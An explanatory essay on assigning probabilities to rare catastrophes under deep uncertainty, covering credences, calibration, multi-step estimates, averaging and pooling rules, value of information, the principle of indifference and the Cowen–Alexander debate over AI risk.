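# Assigning probabilities to unlikely catastrophes when the key parameters are deeply uncertain

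## Why rare catastrophes are hard to put a probability on

A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity or brings down civilisation. Human extinction is the extreme case, and commonly cited causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large asteroid impacts. Governments and charities want to know how likely such events are because money they spend on one danger can't go to another. But the most severe of these events have never happened, so nobody can quantify the risk from data on past events, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out.

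Researchers still assign probabilities to rare catastrophes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 such estimates and found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Estimates for a single danger can differ by several orders of magnitude. People disagree about whether such a wide spread is a reason to worry, a reason to relax, or neither.

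### Frequencies and credences

One view treats a probability as a frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of heads in a run of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a difficulty for this view, the "problem of the single case". If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair or biased the coin. Extinction is also a single case. Its frequency so far is zero, but it would also be zero in a very dangerous world where extinction had not yet happened.

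Most work on extreme risks therefore uses credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, expressed as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credences to betting. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.1 should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so in that case the ticket only illustrates the strength of the belief. People can have credences about events that happen once or never, but two people with the same facts can hold different credences.

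Evidence is supposed to bring people's differing estimates closer together. A prior is the probability a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose someone gives 50% each to two hypotheses: that a certain disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening every year, and that it has a one-in-a-million chance. If a century passes without the disaster, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis drops only from 50% to 47.5%, because both hypotheses made a quiet century likely. In most sciences the exact prior matters little because evidence keeps arriving. With existential risk the evidence is sparse, as Beard and colleagues note, so the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

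A common source of priors is the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a comparable class of past cases. Hellman, in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis over Cuba, a base rate of 6% a year. But the base rate depends on which cases are treated as comparable, and counting cases cannot settle that choice. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives two base rates for advanced AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one and, by Alexander's account, wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%.

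A probability can be very small and still be easy to estimate. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the British national lottery, where a given set of numbers has one chance in 13,983,816, which can be calculated because the rules of the draw are known. Asteroid impacts are harder to estimate, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Neither method works for catastrophes that depend on politics or on technology that does not exist yet.

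### Checking a forecast of something that has not happened

Weather forecasters earn trust by being well calibrated, which means that it rains on about 10% of the days they give a 10% chance of rain. This can be checked because there are many such days. Rare events offer few cases or none, and a short record can mislead. Beard and colleagues imagine that the true chance of an asteroid of a certain size striking the Earth is 0.4% a year. There is about a two in three chance that a century of records would contain no strike, and a simple count would then put the risk at zero.

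In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions cannot stand in for a record on rare catastrophes. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts are identical for events with a probability of at least 1%, but the second forecaster reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, an error of four orders of magnitude.

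The error barely affects ordinary scores. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), in which a 1% forecast for an event that does not occur scores 0.0002. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is more sensitive at low probabilities, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two forecasters apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

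Those totals are probably too high. They are based on the two forecasters answering different sets of questions, so luck in which questions each one gets obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under either rule. But the number needed grows as the probabilities shrink. It takes about 30,000 independent questions with known answers to detect that a forecaster is saying one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million, and no such collection exists for global catastrophes.

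Skill at forecasting other events may also not transfer to rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year would persuade nobody, because the two subjects have so little in common. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. A team of accurate forecasters tries to predict the median forecast of another such team. This gives feedback in days instead of decades, but it directly measures only agreement among skilled people, who could all be wrong.

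### Multiplying through a chain of steps

Even when a catastrophe has no precedent, there may be data on some of the steps that would lead to it. A multiplicative estimate breaks the event into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Goodwin and Wright think this makes the judgments psychologically easier, because people have trouble telling 0.00001 from 0.0000001 but can think sensibly about the more frequent events that might lead up to a disaster. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise treats questions about components, such as whether a command-and-control system's communications work, as potentially easier to answer than questions about the overall risk.

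Suppose an engineered soil microbe could ruin the world's wheat. It would have to escape from a trial field this century, survive in the wild, spread to every major wheat region, and do all this before anyone finds a remedy. The probabilities of these four steps are the model's parameters, the quantities whose values somebody must supply. If an expert can say only that each is between 1% and 50%, the chance of disaster could be anywhere from one in 100 million (all four at 1%) to one in 16 (all four at 50%). These results differ by a factor of about six million, although each parameter varies by only a factor of 50.

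Quoting the two extremes overstates the uncertainty, because the four parameters will seldom all be at the same end of their ranges. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each parameter from a distribution, multiplying the values, and repeating this many thousands of times. One popular choice is the log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude in a range the same probability. If the range is 1% to 50%, for example, a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 25% and 50%. If the expert's doubts about the four steps are independent, 90% of the results for the wheat disaster fall between about one in 1.7 million and one in 960.

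Turning that spread into one number requires choosing a summary. The median is one in 40,000, while the arithmetic mean is about one in 4,000. A minority of high results pulls the mean up so far that five results in six fall below it. Another option, popular for combining several people's forecasts, is the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the *n* odds together, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back to a probability. If three experts say 10%, 0.1% and one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 3.4%, the median is 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.05%.

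The starting distribution matters as much. Giving equal weight to every value between 1% and 50%, instead of to every order of magnitude, raises the arithmetic mean for the wheat disaster from one in 4,000 to about one in 240. Either choice might pass for an uninformative prior, a starting distribution meant to express ignorance. A situation is deeply uncertain when the evidence does not settle, even roughly, which distribution to use.

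Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war has the same structure. The historical count gives a 6% chance each year of a potential trigger over Cuba. One of the three past triggers led to a crisis, so the chance of a crisis is a third of that, or 2% a year. There were no data on how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, so Hellman turned to people who had lived through 1962. President Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had thought them nearer 1%. Hellman discounted the optimists, partly because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines, and used 10% to 50%. The result is a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, before a fourth step for escalation to full-scale war. Bundy's figure would have lowered the bottom of the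 range tenfold, to 0.02%.

Estimates can differ by much more. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that research on dangerous influenza viruses would create a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, according to a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started from the same accident records but adjusted the factors for one laboratory in Rotterdam. Fouchier divided the infection rate by ten to account for sealed cabinets and training, while granting that the size of that effect is unknown, and lowered it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. Fouchier then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because treated staff would shed less virus, and by another 100 because of quarantine. The result was less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues put the gap between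 the two estimates at more than seven orders of magnitude. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later, very detailed assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific gave 0.002% to 0.1% a year for accidents in the whole United States.

Part of the difficulty is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the quantities in a model whose structure everyone accepts. For example, nobody knows whether the cabinets and training reduce the risk by a factor of ten or three. Fouchier's chain of factors is also subject to model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model or argument itself is right. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure, so one unnoticed accident would disable both safeguards. Multiplying separate factors can miss this dependence, and giving the factors wider ranges would not correct the error.

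A famous example of a wrong model comes from finance. Goodwin and Wright cite Nassim Taleb's point that the Black Monday stock market crash of 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations. If price changes followed the normal distribution, as many financial models assume, a fall that large should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. The better explanation is that price changes have a fat tail, which means that probability falls off slowly as changes get more extreme, so very large movements still have a non-negligible probability.

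### Three answers to wide uncertainty

A wide range of probabilities for a catastrophe justifies alarm only if there is some reason to put appreciable credence on the high end, since people can fail to rule out almost anything. Suppose the honest range runs from one in a million to one in ten. Some people find the width itself alarming, because they can't rule out one in ten, and a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is intolerable. Model uncertainty strengthens their worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that the final probability has to account for how error-prone the first assessment was, and that for unlikely disasters the chance of such error is often the largest part of it.

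Others find the same wide uncertainty reassuring, because nobody has shown any specific disaster to be likely. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued along these lines that no one can foresee where a radical technology like AI leads, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. The situation is as uncertain as any could be, but listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want does not bring the danger down to 1%. This answers the simple argument from counting possibilities, but not a statistical version of it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities spans orders of magnitude, since a few high values pull the mean above most of the distribution. The wheat disaster has this kind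 of distribution, with five draws in six below the mean.

A third possibility is that the width of the uncertainty changes nothing, because only the average probability matters. If everyone agrees that one risk is exactly 1%, and another is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the credence in disaster is 1% in both cases. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should pay the same for a given one-off precaution against either risk, though research is worth more for the second, where it could reveal which value is true. This is the simplest of the three answers, but it assumes there is a single average to use. Under deep uncertainty, the choice of distribution can move the average from one in 4,000 to one in 240.

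Judging between these answers starts with probability theory, which bears on which average a credence should equal and how much follows from ignorance alone. The record of mistaken safety calculations comes next, as evidence of how often the model is at fault. Simulations follow, first of the Drake equation, which multiplies uncertain factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and then of multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe. They can show how much of a result comes from the input ranges, but not whether those ranges are right. Physical measurement can narrow a range, and the test case is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The remaining evidence comes from historical records of past risk estimates and of survival so far, then experiments on how people judge small probabilities, and finally forecasting tournaments, which score people's predictions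 and so bear on whose credences deserve weight.

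## Probability theory: which average of an uncertain risk is the credence

Engineers are about to start an experimental reactor. They are 90% confident that the design is sound, in which case the reactor has a 0.1% chance of exploding at start-up. They have 10% credence that it has a hidden flaw, which would raise the chance to 50%. These two risks differ by a factor of 500, and the engineers want a single credence that the reactor will explode.

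### The mean over the possibilities

The law of total probability provides one. When exactly one of several possibilities is true, the probability of an event is a sum with one term for each possibility: the chance that the possibility is true, times the chance of the event if it is. For the reactor this gives

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

The credence is therefore 5.09%, the arithmetic mean of the two risks weighted by how likely each one is. The median is only 0.1%, because the design is probably sound, and the geometric mean of odds with the same weights is about 0.2%. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) gives the general result. It treats the uncertain risk as a number that a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. Consistency then requires the probability of a single occurrence to be the mean of that number's distribution rather than the median, which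 some had suggested.

To see why, suppose a ticket pays $100 if the reactor explodes. Among 1,000 reactors of different designs in this position, about 900 would be sound and would produce an average of 0.9 explosions in total, while the 100 flawed ones would produce about 50. Someone who sold one ticket on each reactor would pay out $5,090 on average, so the break-even price is $5.09 per ticket. If the seller charged 10 cents, the price based on the median risk, the tickets would bring in only $100.

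Mispricing the ticket for a single reactor also loses money, so the argument doesn't depend on having 1,000 reactors. Suppose an engineer sells a trader the explosion ticket for 20 cents, in line with the geometric mean of odds. The trader also sells the engineer a flaw ticket, which pays $49.90 if an inspection finds a flaw, for $4.99, a fair price at a credence of 10%. After the inspection, the trader sells the explosion ticket back at its new fair price. If there is a flaw, the trader receives $50 and pays the engineer $49.90 for the flaw ticket. If there is no flaw, the trader receives 10 cents. The trader ends up $4.89 ahead in both cases, and only a starting price of $5.09 for the explosion ticket would have prevented this.

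For a single bet, an uncertain risk is equivalent to a known risk with the same mean. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a coin from a gambler's basement. Someone who has no idea which way the coin might be biased should bet on the next toss as if it were fair.

Bates's complaint about means applies to the reactor, since its actual risk is below the mean nine times out of ten, but $5.09 is still the fair price. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also generally compares mean risks with its safety limits, and that the mean in a typical reactor study falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. Bates's figure of 1.6% for an AI catastrophe depends on preferring a different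 average to the mean.

Almost all of the 5.09% comes from the possible flaw. If a sound reactor's risk were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the credence would fall only to 5.00%. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut it to 2.6%. When the possible risks span many orders of magnitude, how probable the high ones are usually matters more than how small the low ones are.

### Several uncertain steps

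The mean of a multiplicative estimate equals the product of its factors' means if a person's doubts about the factors are independent, meaning that learning the true value of one would not change their beliefs about the others. In the wheat disaster, the mean for each step is about 12.5%, and multiplying four of these gives one in 4,000, the same as the simulation. An expert who knew that every step had a chance of exactly 12.5% would have the same credence, so the fiftyfold range for each step makes no difference to the result.

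Multiplying the mean probabilities of two steps gives the wrong credence when the uncertainties about them are correlated. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so each mean is 50%. If the uncertainties are independent, the credence in disaster is 25%. If the two probabilities are always high together or low together, their product is 81% half the time and 1% the other half, and the credence is 41%. If one is always high when the other is low, the credence is 9%. In general, the mean of the product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together.

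Doubts about the steps of a catastrophe are often connected because they depend on the same facts. An expert who underestimates how hardy the soil microbe is will underestimate both its chance of surviving in the wild and its chance of spreading. In the extreme case where all four wheat probabilities are the same unknown number, the credence rises from one in 4,000 to one in 250.

Drouin and colleagues give an example from reactor safety in which a system fails only if both of its valves fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both valves from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. The mean failure probability of a valve is 1.5 in 1,000, and squaring it gives 2.3 in a million for the system. The correct mean, which accounts for this shared error, is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. The gap grows with more valves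 or wider uncertainty. Squaring the mean can also lead analysts to leave out dangers, because they commonly drop any combination of failures whose calculated frequency falls below a threshold, such as one in a billion per year.

The engineers' ignorance of the failure rate would link the two estimates even if the valves failed independently of each other. This link is different from a common cause, such as a power cut that disables both valves. Making each step conditional on the steps before it accounts for common causes, but it accounts for shared ignorance only if the analyst also revises the later probabilities to reflect what the earlier steps would reveal.

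### Facing the same risk repeatedly

Suppose the engineers plan to start the reactor ten times, and any flaw would persist throughout. A sound reactor has about a 1% chance of exploding during the ten start-ups, while a flawed one is almost certain to explode. Since the reactor has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of being flawed, the overall chance of an explosion is about 11%. A reactor with a known risk of 5.09% per start-up would have a 41% chance of exploding over the same ten start-ups. The uncertain reactor is safer over ten start-ups, although the two are equally dangerous on the first.

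Each safe start-up is evidence that the design is sound. After one, the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the risk of the next start-up falls from 5.09% to about 2.7%. After ten, that risk is close to 0.1%. If the engineers instead knew that every start-up carried a 5.09% risk, a safe one would give them no reason to change their estimate.

An explosion also changes the credence. If one reactor of this design explodes, the credence that a second one will explode on its first start-up rises from 5.09% to 49%. Before either is started, the chance that both will explode is 2.5%, almost ten times what it would be if the two risks were independent. Howard notes that even when nuclear power plants have a low probability of failure, one failure can sharply raise the probability that must be assigned to another in the same group.

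Uncertainty with a fixed mean therefore doesn't reduce the average number of disasters. Ten reactors of this design, started once each, would produce 0.51 explosions on average whether the risk is uncertain or known. Uncertainty concentrates the explosions in the case where there is a flaw, which lowers the chance of at least one. That helps if only the first disaster matters, as with extinction, but makes no difference if losses are simply added up. Because an average count differs from the chance of at least one, an estimate can likewise have many civilisations on average and still a good chance of an empty galaxy.

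The safe procedure is to calculate the quantity of interest under each possibility and only then take the mean. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which averaging too early leads to the wrong answer. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and they are equally likely to be right. The institution lasts 10 years on average if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is, so its expected lifespan is 505 years. Averaging the two risks first gives 5.05% a year, which would suggest a lifespan of only about 20 years.

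Economists have found a related effect. In a model by Acharya, Sundaresan and colleagues, uncertainty about how often disasters arrive can make people better off before one strikes, but uncertainty about how long a disaster will last makes the disaster much worse.

### What stays fixed when the uncertainty widens

Whether wider uncertainty about a probability should raise a credence depends on what stays the same as the range grows. If the mean probability stays the same, so does the credence for a single event.

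Greater uncertainty about a risk can raise the credence a lot even if the median stays the same. Risk analysts often use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The mean of this distribution, which is the credence, equals the median multiplied by exp(*σ*²/2), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, *σ* is about 2.3 and the mean is about 14 times the median, so a median of one in a million gives a credence of about one in 70,000. With half an order of magnitude, the mean is only about twice the median, while with two orders it is about 40,000 times the median. These multipliers hold only for small risks, because a log-normal distribution has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%.

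Wider uncertainty can also lower a credence. Suppose the wheat expert decides that the chance of each step might be as low as 0.01%, and extends the log-uniform range down to that figure while leaving the top at 50%. The mean for each step falls from 12.5% to 5.9%, and the credence in the disaster falls from one in 4,000 to one in 84,000.

When an expert puts a risk at "one in a million, give or take a factor of ten", the credence depends on what the one in a million stands for. If it is the rate at which the expert would bet, it is already a mean, and raising it to allow for the uncertainty would count that uncertainty twice. If it is the median of a log-normal distribution, and the factor of ten is one standard deviation, the credence should be about 14 times higher.

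### Combining several people's opinions

The engineers were averaging over possible states of the world, using their own credences as weights. Pooling is a different problem, in which several people each report a probability and someone has to combine the reports into one credence. The right method depends on where the reports came from, as another of Ord's examples shows. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, and whoever has the king wins. A looks at their own card and says C has a 50% chance of winning, so A does not have the king. B also says 50%, so B does not have it either. C must therefore have the king, and the right answer is 100%, which no average of 50% and 50% could produce.

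Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions under which various pooling rules are exactly right. Applied to two experts who say 10% and 0.1%, their results give very different answers:

| How the reports arose | Correct rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's assumptions hold, with equal chances for each | Arithmetic mean | 5.05% |
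| Independent evidence, starting from a shared prior of 50% | Multiply the odds | 0.01% |
| The same, but each expert overstates the evidence by squaring the odds | Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% |
| Independent evidence, starting from a shared prior of 0.1% | Multiply the odds, then divide by the prior odds | 10% |

The expert who says 0.1% found no evidence either way, since 0.1% was also the prior. The last answer is therefore the other expert's 10%.

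People who pool forecasts rarely know which of these conditions holds, so they look for a good default. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds, partly because it outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median in a comparison covering 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. These results are useful evidence about everyday forecasts, but the Metaculus comparison used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, and the two means differ most outside that range.

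Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean throws away information. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says one in 1,000. If the insider had instead said one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

Sevilla also argues from consistency. Suppose Ann says 10%, Ben says 0.1%, and then a warning sign appears that both consider ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.5% whether we pool their opinions before or after they update on the sign. The arithmetic mean gives 35% if we pool first and 27% if we pool afterwards. But this mismatch comes from giving Ann and Ben equal weight throughout. If exactly one of them has the right view, the sign is evidence for Ann's, because she thought it more likely to appear, and her weight should rise from 50% to 65%.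 With that correction, the arithmetic mean gives 35% in either order.

Ord's main objection concerns decisions. Someone can choose between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which the two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean but only about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, so the choice of rule reverses the decision. If the lower estimate drops to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about one in 100,000. If the lower estimate is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so a single overconfident expert can block any precaution.

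A post on the forum LessWrong, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, adds that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether the others were also assessed.

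The arithmetic mean can also mislead. One reader of the post imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make buying tickets look like an excellent investment. Another reader replies with an example where the estimates are the same but the outlier is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth says one in ten after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

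Sevilla and Ord disagree less than this suggests. Sevilla accepts the arithmetic mean for models based on mutually exclusive assumptions, and recommends the geometric mean of odds for people who have already weighed everything they know, including one another's arguments. A simulation by a commenter on the LessWrong post supports using the geometric mean in the second case. The simulated experts all watched the same stream of information but stopped at different random times, and those who had seen more tended to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, gave those forecasts more influence and performed better.

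Published estimates of catastrophic risk often look like rival models. For example, the influenza estimates of Lipsitch and Inglesby and of Fouchier differ over Fouchier's safety factors. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is taken as 0.03% a year and Fouchier's as one in 33 billion, the arithmetic mean is 0.015%, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in ten million. Using the geometric mean would let the disputed safety factors cut the estimated risk more than a thousandfold. A reader who thinks each side equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, and one who doubts Fouchier's safety factors should give his estimate less weight.

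### The value of finding out

Two risks with the same credence can call for different next steps. In an example Pearl borrows from medicine, a patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, judging from the clinic's past cases. The doctor asks questions before ordering an invasive test, because the answers could change that figure a lot. If it is still 10% afterwards, the doctor may reasonably order the test, since little else is likely to change the figure.

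Decision theorists calculate how much it is worth paying to answer such questions. Suppose an explosion would cost $100 million and the engineers can rule it out with a $3 million precaution. At a credence of 5.09%, the expected loss is $5.09 million, so they should pay for the precaution. Now suppose an inspection could show for certain whether the design has a flaw. If it does, they pay the $3 million. If it doesn't, they skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $100,000. Their expected cost falls from $3 million to $390,000, so the inspection is worth up to $2.61 million. It would be worth nothing for a reactor with a known risk of 5.09% and no flaw to look for.

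The $2.61 million is the expected value of perfect information about the flaw. *Value of Information* (2017) defines this as the expected loss from the best decision available now, minus the expected loss from the decision one would make knowing the true value. No study of the question can be worth more than this, and an inspection that sometimes misses flaws is worth less. Knowing in advance whether the explosion will happen would be worth slightly more, about $2.85 million, because the engineers would then pay for the precaution only when they needed it. Howard shows that knowing whether the event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its probability.

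Research may not be worth paying for even when uncertainty is wide. If the precaution cost only $50,000, the engineers should buy it even for a sound reactor, whose expected loss is $100,000. No inspection result would change their decision, so the inspection would have no value. *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk (GCR) Information* applies this kind of analysis to asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war, and values research by how much it could improve the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk.

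The answers also have to be obtainable. Pearl imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor is no surer of the 10% than before, but waiting would now achieve nothing, so the doctor must decide about the test using only the 10%.

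## Probability theory: what ignorance alone supports

The doctor's 10% came from the clinic's past cases. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases, so people have tried to derive a starting probability from ignorance alone.

### Equal chances for every possibility

The French mathematician Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, where the cases are ones "we may be equally undecided about". Someone who knows only that a die has six faces would therefore give each face one chance in six. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called this the principle of indifference, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one of them.

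Keynes also showed that the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour has no more reason to think it red than not red, so the chance of red is 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% each for black and blue, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours can't add up to 150%. Disasters raise the same problem. Survival gets 50% if the possibilities are "humanity survives the century" and "it does not", but 25% if they are "survival, nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid". People's actual estimates also shift with how the options are divided.

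Counting only the most detailed possibilities works for two tossed coins, which have four equally likely results rather than three (no heads, one head or two heads). Norton argues in *Problems for Probability* that this works because we know how coin tosses behave. If the two coins are in a collector's display case, the collector may well have chosen to show one head and one tail, so the four results need not be equally likely. For the book, there is no most detailed list of possibilities, because colours form a continuous spectrum. Laplace had already warned that one of the most delicate points in the theory was judging how possible each case is.

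Continuous quantities bring a further difficulty, because indifference gives different answers depending on which quantity it is applied to. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates this with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face area of 1 cm², so indifference about area gives 1/4. Indifference about volume gives 1/8.

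The same thing happens with a disaster whose yearly chance is constant but unknown. Giving equal weight to every yearly chance from 0 to 1 implies a 99% chance of the disaster within a century, while giving equal weight to every chance per century implies 50%.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes and the statistician Harold Jeffreys looked for priors that do not depend on how the problem is described. For example, a length should have the same prior in inches as in centimetres. Van Fraassen explains that only the log-uniform distribution meets this condition, and it gives consistent answers about cubes. If the edges are between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that an edge is at most 2 cm is 63%, whether the calculation uses edge lengths or face areas.

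Using a log-uniform distribution to represent ignorance gives inconsistent answers for a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half the liquid is water is 27% if the distribution is applied to the water's share of the glass, but 50% if it is applied to the ratio of wine to water.

This matters for catastrophes because the chance of disaster and the chance of safety add up to 100%, just as the wine and the water add up to 10 cc. Suppose a risk is somewhere between 10% and 90%. A log-uniform distribution for the risk gives a 27% chance that it is at least 50%. A log-uniform distribution for the odds of disaster makes that chance 50%, and one for the chance of safety makes it 73%.

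By van Fraassen's account, Jaynes accepted that the wine and water puzzle remained unsolved and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to produce a definite prior. Keynes had tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting the alternatives it applied to, but Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, argued that even the restricted version gave contradictory answers. Van Fraassen considers the question closed, but *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* calls it undecided because nobody has proved a consistent version either possible or impossible. Until someone finds one, choosing a prior takes judgement, as it does when climate scientists estimate future warming.

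### A risk between one in a million and 1

Suppose we know only that a disaster's chance of happening next year is between one in a million and 1. The table shows how the credence, which is the mean, depends on the prior and on the limits of the range.

| Possible risks | Prior | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1 | Uniform | 50% | 50% |
| One in a million to 1 | Log-uniform | 0.1% | 7.2% |
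| One in a trillion to 1 | Log-uniform | One in a million | 3.6% |
| One in a million to 50% | Log-uniform | 0.07% | 3.8% |
| One in a million to 1% | Log-uniform | 0.01% | 0.11% |

The mean of a log-uniform distribution between *a* and *b* is (*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the range from one in a million to 1, this is roughly 1/13.8, or 7.2%. About nine-tenths of that mean comes from values between 10% and 100%. The risk has a one-in-six chance of falling in that range, where it averages 39%. Values below 1% contribute only a hundredth of the mean.

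The upper limit therefore has far more influence than the lower one. Moving the floor from one in a million to one in a trillion halves the credence, but lowering the ceiling from 100% to 50% nearly halves it too. A ceiling of 1% brings the credence down to 0.11%. Getting the same result by lowering the floor alone would require a floor of one in 10<sup>400</sup>. Evidence that the risk can't be high therefore lowers the credence much more than an argument that the disaster might be extremely improbable.

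A long safe record is evidence of this kind. Suppose a disaster is one that people would survive and record, its yearly chance is constant, and a century has passed without it. Someone who started with the log-uniform prior would now put the chance for the next year at 0.11%, down from 7.2%. The uniform prior gives 1/102, or 0.98%, an example of Laplace's rule of succession. Both credences have fallen more than fiftyfold, although they still differ by a factor of nearly nine. A single year without the disaster would cut the log-uniform credence from 7.2% to 3.9%. Lowering the prior's floor a millionfold would cut it only slightly more. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no safe record to provide this evidence.

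### Cowen and Alexander on AI

In 2023 Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander disagreed about what this kind of ignorance implies for AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of the printing press really knew what changes it would bring, and says the same of AI. Cowen answers predictions of a high extinction risk with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Cowen also suspects that people who argue about the subject at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated future would hold together. In a podcast later that spring, summarised in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI risk need to make a more convincing case.

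Replying to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the reasoning that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so answered several. If Cowen is appealing to a low base rate, the debate becomes what some people call "reference class tennis", in which one side cites past inventions and the other cites successor species.

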